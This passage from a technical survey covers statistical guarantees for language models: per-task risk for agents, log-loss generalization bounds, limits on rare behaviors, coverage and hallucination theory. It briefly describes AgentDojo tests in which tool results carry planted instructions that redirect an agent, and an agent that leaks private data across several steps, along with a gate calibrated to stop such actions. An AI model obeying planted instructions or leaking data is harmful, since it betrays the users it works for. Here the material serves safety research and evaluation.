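If each of 50 steps has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 50 times 0.1%, or 5%, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the chance is $1-0.999^{50}$, or about 4.9%. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) similarly places the risk of a whole task between the risk of its riskiest step and the sum of the risks of all its steps.

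Even a reliable agent is likely to make an error somewhere in a long enough task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that an agent that gets 99% of its steps right has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, if errors are independent. The paper treats this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from errors and one error can make another more likely. In repeated runs on one benchmark, a step that departed from the usual path was associated with a 22.7-point increase in departures at the next step. If errors cluster like this, fewer tasks contain an error than if errors were independent and occurred at the same average rate per step.

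Testing single steps is most convincing when the steps are alike. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the per-step success rate from a random subset of steps in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The per-step error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew.

Labels for single steps can also miss harm that arises from a combination of steps. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organization. Each action may look acceptable by itself, but together they leak private data.

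A per-task loss avoids these problems. If the operator draws 3,000 whole tasks at random and finds no harm in any of them, she can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of tasks are harmful. Only the tasks have to be independent, so the steps within a task may depend on each other in any way. To reach the same limit from single steps without assuming independence, she would have to show that at most 0.002% of steps fail. She would need about 150,000 clean steps, each from a different task, and would still miss harm that no single step reveals.

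Yu and colleagues measured the difference on AgentDojo, a test environment in which tool results can contain planted instructions that try to redirect the agent. They recorded 984 tasks from each of two models and calibrated a gate that stops the agent when an action looks too risky. One version limited a per-step rate, which was 1 divided by the number of actions if the task caused harm and 0 otherwise. This rate stayed within its budget, but the share of tasks with harm did not. At three of the four reported settings, the gate left that share unchanged, at 13.3% in two and 22.5% in the third. When they calibrated the gate on whole tasks, the average share of tasks with harm stayed within the budget.

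The guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, like the usual conformal one. It also relies on replaying recorded tasks, which works if the gate does nothing until it stops the agent. If the gate warns the agent or lets it try again, the agent's later actions may change, and the operator has to record new tasks with the gate in place.

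## How bounds on a language model's log loss are obtained

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and log loss measures how well it does this. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

$$\ell=-\ln p(\text{next token}\mid\text{earlier tokens}).$$

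Log loss computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model assigned it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 nats if the model assigned it 1%. A model that assigns equal probability to all $V=50{,}000$ tokens has a loss of $\ln V$, about 10.8 nats, on every token, so any upper bound above that is vacuous.

Researchers developed bounds on log loss to explain why large models predict new text almost as well as their training text, even though they have enough parameters to memorize a great deal. These learning bounds are calculated from the training data and put an upper limit on the generalization gap, which is the difference between a model's loss on its training text and its expected loss on newly drawn text.

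### Three obstacles

When a loss varies within a range of width $\Delta$ instead of between 0 and 1, the penalty that a learning bound adds to the training loss grows in proportion:

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $P(h)$ is again the model's prior probability. The formula requires $n$ independent draws, but each token depends on the ones before it. It also requires a finite $\Delta$, but log loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the token that occurs a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

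The third obstacle is the model's size, because the bound is useful only if $\ln(1/P(h))$ is small compared with $n$. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. If whole documents count as the independent draws, even one bit per parameter therefore makes $\ln(1/P(h))$ far larger than $n$.

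Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training. They made the loss finite by prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's probabilities with a uniform guess:

$$p_s=(1-\alpha)\,p_h+\frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Every token now has a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so the loss is at most $\ln(V/\alpha)$. With 50,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.1$, that is 13.1 nats. But the probability of the right token can fall by up to a tenth, which adds at most 0.11 nats to the average loss. An $\alpha$ of 0.001 adds almost nothing to the average but raises the maximum to 17.7 nats. The analyst can choose $\alpha$ after training, as long as the model's description includes the choice.

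### Whole documents and tiny descriptions

Lotfi and colleagues treated each document as one independent draw. Suppose there are ten million documents and the loss has a range of 13 nats. To keep the penalty in the bound to one nat, the analyst has to describe the model in about 171,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. For their smallest model, which had 124 million parameters, that is about one bit for every 700 parameters.

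One way to keep the description of a trained model short is to restrict what training can change. The model starts from random weights, which anyone can reproduce from a short seed. Training then adjusts a limited set of numbers, and a fixed random projection turns these into changes to the weights. The description needs only the rounded values of those numbers and a few settings.

The resulting bound was 8.4 nats, compared with 10.8 for uniform guessing. Without the compression, the bound for the same architecture was 49 nats. The 8.4-nat bound was about 1.1 nats above the compressed model's loss on validation text, which was 7.3 nats. But the compressed model had learned rather little. It often wrote ungrammatical text, and the ordinary model's validation loss was only 3.0 nats.

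Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models got better bounds. The evidence for this is thin, because the bounds for models with 124 million to 849 million parameters all lie between 8.28 and 8.40 nats and don't fall steadily with size. However, the researchers had tuned their settings thoroughly only for the smallest model.

### Counting tokens

A training set contains far more tokens than documents, and a martingale inequality makes it possible to count them. Let $\ell_k$ be the loss on token $k$, and compare it with its expected value given the earlier tokens:

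$$d_k=\mathbb{E}[\ell_k\mid x_{<k}]-\ell_k.$$

The average of $d_k$ is zero whatever the earlier tokens are. It is like a gambler's winnings in one round of a fair game, where the stakes may depend on earlier rounds. The running total of such winnings is a martingale. By Azuma's inequality, if each $d_k$ varies within a range of width $\Delta$, the average of $n$ of them exceeds $\Delta\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$, the same margin as for independent draws.

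Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used this inequality in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. With billions of tokens in the denominator, they could use much longer descriptions. They took published models that others had trained in the usual way and only quantized them, storing each weight in a few bits. They report their bounds in bits, and the table shows them converted to nats.

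| Model | Text used for the bound | Bound | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 9 billion tokens | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 9 billion tokens | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 9 billion tokens | 7.3 | 10.8 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3.0 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 3.1 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.4 | 10.4 |

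These bounds apply to models that write fluent text, and simple word statistics can't explain them. The researchers calculated the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones. The best Markov chain bound was 7.3 nats, compared with 5.3 for the smallest GPT-2. The chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the base models, which the researchers attribute to fine-tuning for dialogue.

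Within each family, however, the bound gets worse as models grow, even though real models get better, so it can't be used to explain why scale helps. The bound worsens because the model's description grows with the number of parameters while the amount of text stays fixed. A model ten times larger has a penalty about 3.2 times higher.

### A bound that depends on the variance

Finzi and colleagues made two changes. They increased the training data in proportion to the model's size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly compute-optimal (it gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation). They also replaced Azuma's inequality, which gives a bound that depends on the widest range the loss could have, with a Freedman-type inequality, which gives a bound that depends mostly on how much the loss actually varies. Their proof uses the same principle as the betting account behind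 e-values.

The main quantity is the complexity $C$, the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. For $N$ parameters at $b$ bits each and $D$ tokens,

$$C=\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2+\frac1D\ln\frac{|K|}{\delta},$$

where $K$ is a list of constants that the analyst may try, 1,000 in their tests. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{sq}\ \le\ \hat R_h+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+(\hat R_q-\hat R_h).$$

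Here $\hat R_h$ is the original model's training loss, $\hat R_q$ is the quantized model's training loss, and $R_{sq}$ is the expected loss of the model after quantization and smoothing. Finzi and colleagues illustrate the formula with 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, which makes $C$ about 1/9.

| Term | What it pays for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| $C\ln V$ | The length of the description | 1.22 |
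| $\Sigma\sqrt C$ | Variation in the loss from token to token | 0.03 |
| $\sqrt{2C}$ | Smoothing | 0.47 |
| $\hat R_q-\hat R_h$ | Accuracy lost by rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats. A bound near 11 nats would be vacuous. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the token that occurs, and a loss of 3.8 nats to about 2%. The guaranteed performance is far better than guessing but much worse than the model's measured performance. With Azuma's inequality, the description alone would have added about 2.6 nats to the bound instead of 1.22.

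Confidence costs almost nothing here, because the formula divides the term with $\delta$ by the number of training tokens, which is in the billions.

The researchers tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data. They used the version of each model saved after about 20 training tokens per parameter, and quantized it to 4 bits. They left out the largest model because it failed to quantize properly. For the others, both the bound and the training loss improved with model size.

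However, most of the guaranteed gap did not shrink. At 4 bits and 20 tokens per parameter, $C$ is about 0.14 regardless of model size, so the description and smoothing terms add up to about 2 nats for every model. The improvement came from the training loss and the two small terms. Proving that the gap closes required showing that larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

### Shorter descriptions for larger models

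Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in a trained model with prequential coding. In this scheme, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text one token at a time, encoding each token with the model's current probabilities, so the token's code length is its log loss. After each token, both sides train their models on it. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained model. Subtracting the text's code length under the trained model from the total length sent gives an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the estimated information per parameter fell as the models got larger. A rigorous bound needs the length of an actual description of the model, which this estimate does not provide.

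*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a valid description with the same trend. At each step, a student model generates many candidate batches of training text, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce. A teacher trained on real data picks one batch, and the student trains on it. The description records only which candidate the teacher picked at each step. Recording a pick takes almost no bits if the student and teacher already agree, and otherwise about as many bits as their predictions differ by. Repeating the steps from this record rebuilds the student exactly, without the teacher.

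For compute-optimal models, the method needs about one bit per parameter, and fewer for larger models. At one bit, the terms of the Finzi bound that depend on $C$ would be about 0.7 nats in the example above. The bounds are tighter than those for an idealized 4-bit quantization that loses no accuracy, and they tighten as models grow, even when the amount of data stays fixed. On text split into single characters, the gap was 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million parameters. This isn't comparable with 1.8 nats per token, because uniform guessing among 96 characters has a loss of only 4.6 nats.

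The bound applies to the student, which is a different model from the teacher it imitates. The description is also impractical to produce, because the time needed to search for the right candidates grows exponentially with the disagreement between the two models. Qiu and colleagues calculate the description's length without writing it out. This is enough for the theorem, which requires only that a short description exist, but it doesn't produce a smaller file to deploy.

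### What the token-level bound covers

The bounded quantity in the token-level papers is

$$R_{sq}=\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^{D}\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p_{sq}(X_k\mid x_{<k})\ \middle|\ x_{<k}\right].$$

The contexts $x_{<k}$ are those in the training data, and only the next token is redrawn. Suppose the training text includes the words "Adults may take ibuprofen every". The bound covers the model's expected loss if the next word were drawn again from the words that could plausibly have followed, such as "four", "six" or "eight". It doesn't cover a question about ibuprofen that never appeared in the training text.

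This differs from the risk in a held-out certificate, which averages over new cases. An extra rule could make a model predict gibberish after any context containing a word coined since its training. The rule would not change the bounded quantity and would add very little to the model's description.

Lotfi and colleagues state this limit in their token-level paper. They argue that the quantity is still informative because many contexts have several plausible continuations, so a model can't do well just by remembering the one it saw. They also approximated the quantity for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. That is weak support, because nearly every measure of performance improves with size within one family of models.

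The bound also applies to a slightly different model from the one people use, with rounded weights and smoothed predictions. The best $\alpha$ in the formula is about $C/(1+C)$, or 0.1 in the illustration, so when generating text, the smoothed model would pick about one token in ten uniformly from the whole vocabulary. Smoothing is harmless in the proof, where it limits the loss, but the original model's loss has no such limit.

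### Judging the bounds by their aim

These bounds are a poor way to measure a finished model. The ordinary held-out formula gives a margin of 0.07 nats at 95% confidence with 50,000 independent fresh sequences and a smoothed loss that ranges over 13 nats. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) propose a bound that counts the internal features a model uses instead of the bits in its weights. They acknowledge in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* that the held-out bound "would be numerically tighter" than theirs, but write that it "provides no structural insight".

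The bounds are better judged by how well they explain generalization, and there has been progress on this. Finzi and colleagues argue that the generalization gap must shrink at least as fast as the part of the training loss that better models can still remove, or it would eventually dominate the loss on new text. The 2024 bounds grew with model size, the largest terms of the 2025 bound stayed constant, and the 2026 bound shrinks over the sizes tested, up to about a billion parameters. It is still unexplained why larger models have shorter descriptions, and Finzi and colleagues say their information-theoretic argument doesn't explain it.

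Another approach starts from assumptions about text. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, assume that each word depends on general linguistic patterns and on a hidden context specific to its document. They prove how quickly a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can learn to predict such text. Their bound covers new documents, but only those that follow the assumed model of text, which they describe as a starting point for analysis rather than a way to generate text.

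Finzi and colleagues also suggest that it may be more relevant to bound how far the quality of a model's own output falls short of natural text than to bound its log loss on text that people wrote. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of a model's own answers, though only for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. They treat each prompt as one draw and fix in advance the random numbers used to choose the model's words, so that each answer depends only on the prompt, those numbers and the model. Their bound includes a penalty that grows with the compressed length of what fine-tuning changed, as Lamb and colleagues' bound for safety judges does. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy of the compressed models, which kept 84–97%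 of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning.

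## What a log-loss bound implies about a particular behavior

Suppose the medical assistant's developer has a bound on its log loss and wants to know how often it will recommend an overdose. What matters is how far the model's loss lies above the lowest loss that any model could reach on the same text. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that response $y$ follows prompt $x$ in the source of the training data, and let $q(y\mid x)$ be the model's probability for it. The excess loss per response is

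$$K=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right],$$

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero only if the model matches the source exactly. A response's log loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so $K$ is a sum over tokens too, and it grows with the length of the response.

### From excess loss to a limit

Suppose overdose recommendations never occur in the source. A model that makes them in a share $b$ of its responses has only $1-b$ of its probability left for the responses that do occur. At best, it shrinks all of those by the same factor, which adds $-\ln(1-b)$ to the loss on each. So $K$ is at least $-\ln(1-b)$, which means that

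$$b\ \le\ 1-e^{-K}.$$

If a behavior $B$ does occur in the source, Pinsker's inequality limits how far the model's rate can differ from the source's:

$$|q(B)-p(B)|\ \le\ \sqrt{K/2}.$$

The table applies both formulas to responses of 1,000 tokens.

| Excess loss per token (nats) | Excess loss per response, $K$ | Limit if the source never shows the behavior | Limit if 1% of source responses show it |
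|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 8.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 63% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 99.995% | none |

Pinsker's inequality is simple but loose for rare behaviors. For the first row, an exact calculation puts the model's rate between 0.62% and 1.5%. No calculation can give a useful bound for the last row, because a model with an excess of 10 nats could show the behavior almost every time.

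The bounds on real language models are far from the top of this table. In an example from Finzi and colleagues, the guaranteed loss is about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss. Even if the training loss were as low as any model could reach, a model with an excess of 1.8 nats could put 83% of its probability at an average position on tokens that never occur in the source. That limit is for a single token, and a response has hundreds of tokens. The token-level bounds also hold the contexts in the training text fixed, so they don't limit $K$ for new prompts.

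### The unknown entropy of text

A developer can't tell which row of the table applies, because nobody can measure $K$. She can measure the log loss, which is $K$ plus the entropy of the source. Entropy is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can often continue in several ways. After "The patient was born in", for instance, the best a model can do is give each year its true probability. Calculating the entropy of real text would require the true probability of every continuation, but the data contain only the one that someone wrote.

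Researchers can estimate the entropy by fitting a curve to the losses of models of many sizes. The formula that Finzi and colleagues use has one term that shrinks as models grow, one that shrinks with more data, and a constant that estimates the entropy. But the constant is extrapolated to infinite model size and data, and an error of 0.01 nats per token in it would change $K$ by 10 nats for a 1,000-token response. To support a limit of 0.1% for a response of that length, the estimate would have to be accurate to about a millionth of a nat per token.

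Entropy can't be negative, so the log loss is a valid upper limit on $K$. For a model with a loss of 2 nats per token, that limit is 2,000 nats for a 1,000-token response, which is too loose to be useful here. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out an exception when a student model learns from a teacher model whose probabilities are available. The developer can then measure the student's excess loss over the teacher, and the inequalities limit how often the student does things that the teacher never does.

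A developer can compare two models without knowing the source's entropy. When both are tested on the same text, the entropy contributes equally to their losses, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excess losses. The developer can therefore know that one model is 0.05 nats per token closer to the source than the other without knowing how far either is from it.

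### What a rare behavior costs

The inequalities also work in reverse, to show how little a dangerous behavior adds to the loss. Suppose a model matches the source perfectly except on one prompt in a million. On those prompts, it recommends an overdose 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% among the proper responses in the right proportions. Each proper response there has a hundredth of its former probability, so its loss rises by $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. The average increase over all prompts is

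$$10^{-6}\times\ln 100\ \approx\ 0.0000046\ \text{nats per response}.$$

For responses of 1,000 tokens, that is about five billionths of a nat per token. The held-out log-loss test described earlier, with 50,000 sequences, had a margin of 0.07 nats per token, about 15 million times as large. Even if the proper responses to those prompts kept only a billionth of their probability, log loss would rise by just 0.00002 nats per response.

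Much more conspicuous behaviors can also add little to log loss. In an appendix to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) describe a model that outputs only the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. Its loss is at most 4.6 nats per document higher than the ordinary model's. For a 1,000-token document with a loss of 2 nats per token, the increase is less than 0.25%.

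The increase is small because it comes only from the first token of each document, where the new model wrongly gives "yay" a high probability. Once the document has begun with some other word, the new model predicts the rest as well as the ordinary one does. Log loss measures how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote, and here that text steers the model away from the failure, but nothing steers it away when it generates its own text.

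### Resembling the data

A low excess loss means that a model resembles its source, including the source's faults. If 2% of the answers about doses in the training text are dangerously wrong, a model with no excess loss gives dangerously wrong answers to such questions 2% of the time. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the model's rate and the source's in both directions, so a small $K$ guarantees that the model will show a behavior that is common in the data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists errors in the training data among the causes of false statements, since large training sets contain many factual errors and models trained to predict the text can repeat them.

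Developers deal with this by training the model further after it has learned to predict text, for example by rewarding answers that reviewers prefer. This produces a different model, which the original bound doesn't cover. The new model's log loss on ordinary text may well rise while its behavior improves, because it no longer imitates the people who wrote the text. Further training could also introduce behavior that was in neither the text nor the first model.

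### Coverage

Low loss might still indicate how useful a model will be after further training. Chen and colleagues examine this with a quantity they call the coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{x,\,y\sim p}\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

This is the probability that the model underrates a response drawn from the source by a factor of $N$ or more. Despite the name, a low value is good. If $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 3%, the model gives more than a hundredth of the true probability to 97% of the source's responses, weighted by how often they occur.

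Coverage matters for best-of-$N$ sampling, in which a model writes $N$ responses and a scoring program picks the best. If the model gives a good response a hundredth of its probability in the source, sampling a few hundred responses can usually make up for this. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed, provided good responses are reasonably common in the source.

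Excess loss is the average of $\ln(p/q)$, while the coverage profile is the share of cases in which $\ln(p/q)$ is at least $\ln N$. An inequality much like Markov's connects the two. For any $N$ above $e$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\ \le\ \frac{K}{\ln(N/e)}.$$

The $e$ is there because $\ln(p/q)$ can be negative for responses that the model overrates. With an excess loss of 1 nat, the bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ falls to 10% when $N$ is about 60,000. With 10 nats, $N$ must be about $10^{44}$. Best-of-$N$ sampling often works for long responses, although it would be impractical if this bound were tight.

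Chen and colleagues explain this by showing that coverage can improve with much less data than it takes to reduce excess loss. Their simplest example is a source that produces a 1 with some small probability and a 0 otherwise. If the training sample contains only zeros, the model that fits it best assigns a 1 zero probability, so its excess loss is infinite. But the model fails to cover only the 1. With $n$ examples, the uncovered share is at most about $\ln(1/\delta)/n$ with probability $1-\delta$, the same expression as in the zero-failure bound.

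The paper's main theorem extends this to language models in general. For the model that best fits the training data, it bounds $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ using two terms that shrink with the number of examples and grow with the richness of the set of models considered. Neither term depends explicitly on response length. Excess loss does, even in a very simple family of models with one parameter. With $n$ training responses of $H$ tokens each, any method of choosing a model from that family can have an excess loss of at least $H/(4n)$ nats with 25% probability. For 1,000 responses of 10,000 tokens, that is 2.5 nats.

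The theorem assumes that one model in the set matches the source exactly. It also applies to the best-fitting model rather than the one that training finds. For a simplified type of language model, Chen and colleagues show that ordinary gradient descent can bring back the dependence on length, and that limiting the size of each training step removes it.

An experiment tested the idea on an artificial graph-reasoning task where excess loss and coverage could both be calculated. Excess loss fell steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse, and a version of the model with lower loss could do worse at best-of-$N$ sampling. The two measures predicted success about equally well for small $N$, but coverage was the better predictor for large $N$. Making the responses longer raised the final excess loss in proportion, while coverage stayed about the same.

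Good coverage tells us what a model can do, but it puts almost no limit on what the model usually does. Suppose a model matches its source exactly, and someone turns it into the "yay" model. The new model gives every proper response a hundredth of its true probability, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is zero for every $N$ above 100. Best-of-300 sampling would find at least one proper response 95% of the time, but a user who gets a single reply would see "yay" 99% of the time.

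Coverage is a concern for dangerous abilities. If the source contains working instructions for making a poison, a model with good coverage probably assigns them a sizable fraction of the probability they have in the source. Someone who can sample many replies and recognize a correct one can then find the instructions.

### False statements that low loss encourages

The theory gives a lower limit, rather than an upper one, on how often some language models make false statements, often called hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala prove that a model that predicts its training data well in a certain sense must hallucinate at some minimum rate, even if every statement in the training data is true.

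The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Any training sample leaves out some of these facts, and together the missing ones have a certain probability of coming up in future text. A calibrated model, whose probabilities match real frequencies on average, has to give statements outside the sample about that much probability in total. But the training sample doesn't indicate which of the unseen statements are true, and nearly all of them are false.

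An old statistical method estimates the missing probability. Alan Turing devised it, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the sample, divided by the sample's size. If many facts have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet. In the simplest version of Kalai and Vempala's theorem, with probability at least 99%,

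$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is that estimate and $n$ is the number of training documents. Suppose there are a million documents, a fifth of them contain a fact that appears nowhere else, and there are a million possible falsehoods for each fact. A perfectly calibrated model will then hallucinate in at least 19% of its statements of this kind.

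The theorem depends on the strong assumptions that each document contains at most one fact, the training data contain no errors, false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It applies to text that the model produces without a prompt. It gives no reason to expect a model to invent book titles, because most real titles appear many times in the training data, or to get arithmetic wrong, because arithmetic follows rules. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

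Kalai and colleagues extend the result to models that answer prompts and can output "I don't know". They show that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. Their argument uses the model as a classifier that accepts any statement to which the model gives a high enough probability, and tests it on statements that are half valid and half random errors. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus a correction for miscalibration. For arbitrary facts, the lower bound on the model's error rate is again roughly the share of facts that appear once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in a billion training examples appear only once, a calibrated model should get about 19% or more of birthdays wrong.

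#### The role of log loss

These results connect to log loss because training to reduce the loss tends to make models calibrated. Kalai and colleagues consider a small adjustment that multiplies the model's probability for every high-probability statement by the same factor. They show that the miscalibration in their bound equals the rate at which this adjustment changes the loss. If the miscalibration isn't zero, an adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, so training that can make such adjustments should already have made them.

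However, the lower limit follows from calibration and not from any particular value of the loss. Suppose a calibrated model gives 20% of its probability to statements outside its training data, nearly all of them false. If it cuts this to 1% and spreads the rest over statements it has seen, its rate of false statements falls from about 20% to at most 1%. The change adds

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.99}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01}\ \approx\ 0.43\ \text{nats}$$

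to the loss on an average document. In documents of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0004 nats per token. A log-loss bound is therefore far too coarse to distinguish a model that makes things up a fifth of the time from one that rarely does.

For the same reason, the theorems don't make hallucination inevitable for a deployed assistant. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it predicts text poorly. They cite measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. They attribute the hallucinations that remain after further training largely to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores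 better than one that gives that answer when uncertain.

#### Replies to the theorem

Giving up calibration lets a model avoid false statements only if it also stops making new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider the probability that a model, calibrated or not, gives to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and few of them are, then a model that makes new statements will almost certainly make false ones. They also show that more training data can't by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that keeps making new statements. The model in the example above made fewer false statements because it made fewer new statements of any kind.

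Another reply questions the assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, observe that under this assumption a model can discover almost nothing, since a discovery is a true statement that wasn't in the data. They add a frontier of plausible conjectures, each with a probability of being true between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Within the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$, so if every conjecture has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery for each false statement on average.

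In this version of the theory, facts that appear only once in the training data make both hallucinations and discoveries possible. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models on data with different shares of such facts. In one task, the models proposed chemical formulas with given properties, and in the other, they proposed changes to DNA sequences. The correct answers came from work published after the models' original training data ended. In both tasks, a higher share of facts seen once led to more discoveries. The relationship weakened when repeated training on the same data made the models less calibrated.

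The original prediction also has some experimental support. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) studies the share of facts seen once and the degree of calibration because researchers can control both through the training data. According to Uzunoglu and colleagues, hallucination in its simulations varied with the novelty of the training data, as the theorem predicts. The prediction is much harder to check for a deployed assistant, because nobody has a list of the facts in its training data or a count of how often each appears.

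### Log loss as a predictor of ability

Log loss barely limits particular behaviors, but it predicts general ability quite well. Finzi and colleagues write that models get steadily better at most individual tasks as their loss on text falls.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers across the industry should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average log loss per token, so log-perplexity is the log loss itself. OpenAI published the figures for 13 of its models. It tested them before any further training for conversation or other tasks, using code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

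overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the figures. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are in nats per token, the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Small differences in loss can evidently accompany very large differences in what models can do.

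The loss has also begun to fall much faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, argues that the data confirm that training on text still brings improvements.

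Smaller experiments test the link more directly, because researchers can vary one thing at a time. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes and several ways of stretching a limited supply of text. It reports that average accuracy on five language benchmarks followed a single curve against the loss on new text, whatever the model's size or the method. Results on harder tasks, such as mathematics and programming, also followed a single curve. But because small models almost never solve those tasks, the study measured log loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, which makes the agreement with log loss on new text less surprising.

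Averages over many tasks hide a lot of variation. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between saved versions of a model, especially for small models. The loss on correct answers showed smoother trends than accuracy did.

Other studies found cases in which a model with lower loss did worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small during training, and then fine-tuned each model on reasoning tasks. Models with lower loss usually did better after fine-tuning. But in three of the five groups of models, some models with lower loss did worse, and models with similar losses sometimes performed differently. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared two designs for very deep models.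 At one training setting, the standard design had a slightly lower training loss, but the new one did better on the tasks. Because this comparison used loss on the training text, it is weaker evidence that loss on new text can fail to predict task performance.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Large differences in loss predict large differences in average ability, but when the difference is small, the model with the lower loss can be the less able one, particularly after fine-tuning or on a single task. A study of average ability also can't detect a behavior that appears on one prompt in a million, for the same reason that the loss can't.

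Pachocki's proposal needs loss to signal when new abilities are likely to appear, so that developers know when to test more carefully or slow down. It doesn't need loss to limit behavior. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a good candidate for one such signal. He also quotes a commenter who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing development but prefers it to counting computation alone, since much recent progress comes from using computation more efficiently. One limitation is that step-by-step reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity, according to OpenAI's own post. Two systems built on the same base model can therefore have the same published loss even if one reasons at length and solves problems that the other can't.

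## Failures concentrated in a small part of the traffic

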